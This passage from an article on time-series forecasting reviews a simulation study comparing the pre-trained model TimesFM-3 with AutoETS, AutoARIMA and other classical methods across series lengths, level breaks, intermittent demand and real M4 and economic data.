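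On the three processes that fluctuate around a fixed mean, AutoETS was at a disadvantage because its level does not move back towards the mean after a high value, as the best forecast does. This has little to do with its intervals. AutoARIMA can represent such a return, and its scores were within 5 percent of TimesFM-3's. Researchers who used ETS as their only reference would credit the pre-trained model with a gain that an old and simple method also provides.

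### Too little history for a seasonal model

The fifth process is itself an ETS model, with an additive trend and season, so AutoETS should do well on it. Its poor average score hides a sharp change with the length of the series. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error for the software used in the study and for the standard ETS function in R:

| Length | AutoETS | ETS in R | TimesFM-3 | Seasonal naive |
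|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.03 | 3.30 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 48 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 96 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

With 48 or more values, the R version beat TimesFM-3 by about 6 to 9 percent. With 24 values, or two seasonal cycles, AutoETS had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast, although the data came from its own family of models. This happened because AutoETS never chose a seasonal model for series this short, while it always chose one with 48 values.

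The selection rule explains the switch. The software picks the model with the lowest value of

n·ln(SSE) + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of observations, SSE the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. The simplest seasonal model for a cycle of 12 has 15 parameters: two smoothing parameters, a starting level, 11 free seasonal corrections and the error variance. SES has three. With 24 observations, the penalty terms add up to 90 for the seasonal model and 7.2 for SES. To overcome the difference, the seasonal model would have to cut the sum of squared errors by a factor of 31, which means cutting the typical error by 82 percent. With 48 observations the penalties are 45 and 6.5, and a cut of one third is enough.

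A non-seasonal model then forecasts a flat or sloping line through a strong seasonal pattern. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this because it has no parameters to estimate. The same failure would occur with two years of monthly electricity bills or two weeks of daily shop sales. A forecaster who knows that sales peak on Fridays can easily prevent it by requiring a seasonal component or using the seasonal naive forecast until more data arrive.

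The loss of accuracy was much smaller on real series. Ebrahim and colleagues gave the methods only the last 24 values of each of 1,000 monthly M4 series. AutoETS had an error of 1.13, compared with 1.05 for TimesFM-3 and 1.31 for the seasonal naive forecast. Many of those series have a weaker season than the simulated ones, so a model without a season loses less accuracy.

The software caused another failure. On the seasonal ARIMA process with 96 values, AutoETS had an error of 2.41 in the study's Python package and 1.04 in R. The Python version estimated a seasonal smoothing parameter close to zero, so its seasonal pattern could hardly change while the true pattern drifted.

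### A sudden break in the level

In the sixth process, the level jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise after 70 percent of the history. A home's consumption might jump similarly when the household gets an electric car. The point forecast is easy once the estimated level has caught up with the jump, and the two methods' errors differed by only 2 to 5 percent. AutoETS had the lower error at history lengths of 24 and 200, and TimesFM-3 at 48 and 96.

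The intervals differed far more. The classical methods' 80 percent intervals covered 97 to nearly 100 percent of outcomes and were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's. The ETS variance formula treats the break as ordinary noise. In a series of 96 values with noise of standard deviation 2, the jump produces one error of about 20. Its square adds 400/96, or about 4, to an error variance that would otherwise be about 5. The large errors that follow while the level catches up increase the variance further. The software also tends to choose a higher smoothing parameter to follow the jump, which widens the intervals even more at longer horizons.

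TimesFM-3 scores 37 percent better on this process, so its density forecast has a real advantage, but a forecaster could get much of the same improvement by estimating the spread from errors after the break. Neither AutoETS nor the variance formula does this automatically.

### Intermittent demand

In the eighth process, a product sells in 30 percent of periods, five units on average. Here the study gives the pinball loss over all nine quantiles, scaled in the same way:

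| Method | 24 values | 48 values | 96 values | 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoETS | 0.402 | 0.368 | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.325 | 0.307 | 0.288 | 0.291 |
| Quantiles of past sales | 0.314 | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.286 |
| iETS | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.283 | 0.287 |

TimesFM-3's loss was 15 to 19 percent lower than that of AutoETS, whose normal distribution puts probability on negative sales. But at every length, TimesFM-3 did slightly worse than both the quantiles of past sales, which need no model, and iETS, a form of exponential smoothing that models whether a sale occurs separately from its size. On these series, TimesFM-3 beat AutoETS because it avoided an unsuitable distribution, which exponential smoothing can also avoid.

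The simulated process favours forecasts based on the quantiles of past sales, because demand is independent from one period to the next and its level stays constant. On the real Walmart data, ETS beat such forecasts.

TimesFM-3's point forecasts are less useful to a shop because they are medians, which are close to zero here. Always forecasting zero demand gave an even lower absolute error. Averaging the nine quantiles instead removed nearly all of the bias.

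### The worst case in point error

Ebrahim and colleagues also divided each method's mean absolute scaled error by that of the best method for the same process and length, which gives 36 scenarios:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
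| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 31 percent above that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one scenario. This matters to a retailer with millions of series, because nobody can check each one for a failed model. AutoETS's worst ratio outside the two-cycle scenarios comes from the software failure on the seasonal ARIMA process, and would be 2.13 if R's result were used instead.

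The ratios also depend on which other methods were included. With two cycles of the seasonal ARIMA process, the best method was the seasonal naive forecast, which was given the length of the cycle. In a later version of the experiment, the classical methods had to test for seasonality, and the seasonal naive forecast was no longer given the cycle length. AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, although AutoARIMA's error in that scenario had not changed.

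These results also do not extend to pre-trained models in general. Four others had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, about as bad as those of AutoARIMA and AutoETS. Google licenses TimesFM-3 only for non-commercial use, so a utility or retailer would have to get a separate agreement or use one of the less robust models.

The advantage disappeared at longer horizons. Over steps 25 to 48, excluding the process that levels off, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.67 for AutoETS and 1.41 for AutoARIMA. Its 80% intervals covered 76% of outcomes, and those of AutoETS covered 78%. TimesFM-3 did worst on the process that levels off. After the process had settled near 200, the model's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, and nobody can tell why from the network's parameters.

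### From simulated series to real consumption

Ebrahim and colleagues compared their simulated series with real ones on features such as the strength of the trend and seasonality. The nine processes with fixed parameters came close to only 48.5 percent of 1,000 monthly M4 series. Drawing the parameters at random raised this to 75.8 percent. Even then, results on the simulated series did not predict which method would be more accurate on a given M4 series. When the researchers used the relative errors of TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA on the ten most similar simulated series to predict those on each M4 series, the correlation with the actual result was 0.06.

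The study's tests on real data found smaller gaps than most of the simulated processes. The first two columns are for the official M4 test period. The others are for 101 monthly economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than TimesFM-3's documented training data:

| Method | M4: 80% interval score | M4: coverage | Economic series: scaled pinball loss | Economic series: coverage |
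|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex (pre-trained) | 4.40 | 80% | 0.229 | 86% |
| TimesFM-3 | 4.54 | 76% | 0.242 | 84% |
| AutoARIMA | 4.91 | 78% | 0.241 | 91% |
| AutoETS | 4.98 | 78% | 0.262 | 91% |
| Seasonal naive | 6.56 | 78% | 0.381 | 91% |

TimesFM-3 beat AutoETS by 8 to 9 percent, and TiRex beat it by 12 to 13 percent. AutoETS achieved 73 percent of TiRex's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast on M4 and 78 percent on the economic series. These shares are lower than the 91 percent in Erbil, but neither dataset consists of consumption data. Overlap with training data is harder to rule out for M4 than for the economic series.

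The simulated series differ from meter readings in ways that could favour either the pre-trained models or exponential smoothing. Except for the intermittent-demand series, they lie far above zero and mostly have symmetric shocks, so they hardly test the right-skewed distributions on which normal ETS intervals do badly. None has both a daily and a weekly cycle, a combination that would handicap a standard ETS model but not HWT. The longest has 200 values, while a smart meter produces more than 17,000 half-hourly readings a year, enough to estimate a weekly pattern without data from other series. The simulation also has no holidays, promotions or cold spells, and each series is independent of the others.
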